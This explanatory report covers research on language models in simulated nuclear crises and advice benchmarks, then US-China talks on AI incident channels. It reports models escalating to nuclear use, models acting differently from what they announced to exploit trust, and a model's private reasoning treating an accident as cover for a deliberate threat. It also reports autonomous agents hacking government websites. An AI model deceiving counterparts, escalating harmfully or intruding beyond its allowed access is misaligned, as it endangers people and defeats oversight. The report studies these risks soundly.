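Researchers have begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they made different choices when the researchers altered the scenario.

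Payne's simulations, published in February 2026, used newer models and much longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

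On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers used to score them, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

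Payne also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the mildest of which was announcing that it might use nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace that action with a more extreme one. Only that model was told that the change was an accident.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The table shows how often each model reached each level out of the 14 times it played a leader.

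| Model | Used nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne's main text attributes both cases to accidents that escalated the model's less extreme choices, although some footnotes describe the cases as deliberate.

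GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often, and won more often, when games had a deadline. It used them in one of six games without a deadline, losing every game against another model, but in all eight games with a deadline, winning six. A test of whether a model is safe in a slow crisis may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave when time is running out.

Threats seldom made a rival back down. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even a symbolic one.

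The models' actions often differed from their announcements. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool, much as President Nixon wanted enemies to think he was capable of anything.

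Payne calls this deception, but by his account each model saw its rival's announcement only after both had acted, so a false announcement could not mislead the rival about that turn. It could only affect the reputation of the model that made it, though reputation did matter. Near the end of one 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

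Some of these results come from the game's rules, which rewarded escalation directly. A side that launched an all-out attack alone could win before its rival retaliated. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so the game left out the second strike, the main reason real leaders fear starting a nuclear war. In one scenario, the models were even told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Payne's tournament is good evidence that models can behave very differently under pressure, but not much help in judging whether nuclear deterrence works.

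### Asking for advice instead

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that eight models gave without making them compete. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, about half on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country needed advice and sometimes added a sentence about the danger it faced. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

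In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using it, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

This differs greatly from nuclear use in 20 of Payne's 21 games, partly because the two studies count different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, so if every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of the games would contain at least one. Payne's scoring, deadlines and repeated provocations probably account for much of the remaining difference. The studies also used different versions of some models, although both included GPT-5.2.

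The advice was often inconsistent. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted a model only once would not see this variation.

Advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or attack, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real policies, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion. But analysts who used such a model to predict an enemy's actions could overestimate the danger from some enemies. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had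 smaller effects, raising the rate of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, a Chinese model.

On arms control, GLM and Gemini advised against cooperation about 70 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model ERNIE recommended it more than half the time. In a smaller test, models could reject the listed options and propose something else. All 14 answers that did so on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, which is close to the reciprocal restraint that Schelling recommended.

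### Would leaders listen?

Neither study shows what a government would do. Unlike a model, a president has advisers, allies and voters to consider, and could die in the war. Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also says people may be less restrained than they seem, since there are only about 80 years of evidence. His 21 games are too few to firmly establish most of the patterns, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions for comparison.

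The experiments on automated aids give some reason to think that officials would follow a model's advice, but the advice could also restrain them. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' crisis answers, more than any other model. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. The same observation from a human adviser would be useful to a president in a real crisis. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. If AI recognised a missile launch one minute sooner, a president with six minutes to decide would have seven.

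Recognising a danger did not always lead to restraint, however. In another game, Claude described an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose several nuclear strikes to avoid looking weak. Restraint could also backfire if rivals came to expect it. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents escalated freely because they predicted that it would hold back. Governments might do better to use AI to challenge their assumptions than to let it choose their response.

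### Accidents that look like attacks

Payne's rule about accidents resembles a problem governments now face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

After a cyberattack, investigators usually try to establish who did it. In a case like this, they could correctly trace the intrusion to an American company but wrongly conclude that the US government had ordered it. Australia, a close US ally, had little reason to suspect that. China might react differently if an American company's AI agents entered the control system of a Chinese port during a crisis over Taiwan. US officials might not know at first what had happened, and China could not tell from a denial alone whether it was true.

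As such accidents become more common, a victim has more reason to investigate before retaliating. But an attacker could then disguise its operation as a laboratory accident. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would add to the confusion, because a stray agent that damaged a rival's data centre could easily be mistaken for deliberate sabotage.

Quickly telling the other side about an accident would help, but governments may see an advantage in keeping quiet. The models in Payne's games could reveal an accident in a public statement, but in several games Claude's private reasoning treated the rival's ignorance as useful, for example as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

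### What rivals have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements. Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the least willing to make this promise, so the states most tempted to automate the decision may be the last to rule out doing so.

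The promise also allows AI a large role. A president who approves a launch within minutes because an AI system has reported an attack is still making the decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by a large majority on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

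Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The White House said the leaders had decided to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept referring to AI.

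The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech that November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident. The leaders were due to take the plan further in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

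Shortly before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

A channel is also useful only if people answer it and believe what they hear. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if someone answers, they may doubt a claim that an intrusion was an accident, because an attacker would say the same. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim had noticed the intrusion, since an attacker would be unlikely to expose its own operation. Technical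 records that the victim could compare with its own would also help, although they might reveal weaknesses or capabilities that the sender wanted to hide.

Horowitz suggests a more detailed agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deployed, so that a malfunction was less likely to be mistaken for an attack. He thinks the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and an AI version would be harder to verify, because observers can see a ship's movements but not how much of a drone's behaviour its software controls.

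Most of what states have agreed so far is difficult or impossible to verify.

| Step | What a rival could check |
|---|---|
| Statements on human control of nuclear weapons | Very little, because launch procedures and software are secret |
| The UN resolution | How each state voted, but not what its armed forces do |
| The US-China incident channel | Whether someone answers, and whether a warning arrives before an incident becomes public |
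| Sharing methods of testing AI | Whether the methods work, but not whether the other side uses them |

The incident channel is the most promising of these because each government can judge it by experience. If Washington warned Beijing about several accidents that Chinese investigators later confirmed, its next warning would be easier to believe. Building that trust would take time, and a single false assurance could undo it.

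### Shared danger or shared prosperity?

Fear of accidents seems to explain these agreements better than hope of gain. The statement on human control concerned only the danger of nuclear war. Bessent described the new dialogue as protection against shared risks and misunderstandings. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. China's description of the dialogue mentions benefits as well as risks, but neither government has announced a plan to share the wealth from AI. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in foreign data centres.

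Trade may still have helped by giving the leaders reasons to keep meeting. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, earlier summits between Trump and Xi had produced a council to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and another to discuss investment. These arrangements are weak evidence about whether Drexler's proposal could work, because they concern ordinary goods and market access rather than the enormous future gains he has in mind.

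The balance of power probably affected the talks as well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead made it easier for him to approve the discussions. If Chan is right, American support for the dialogue could weaken as China catches up, even though an accident between evenly matched rivals would be no less dangerous. Chan also said that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
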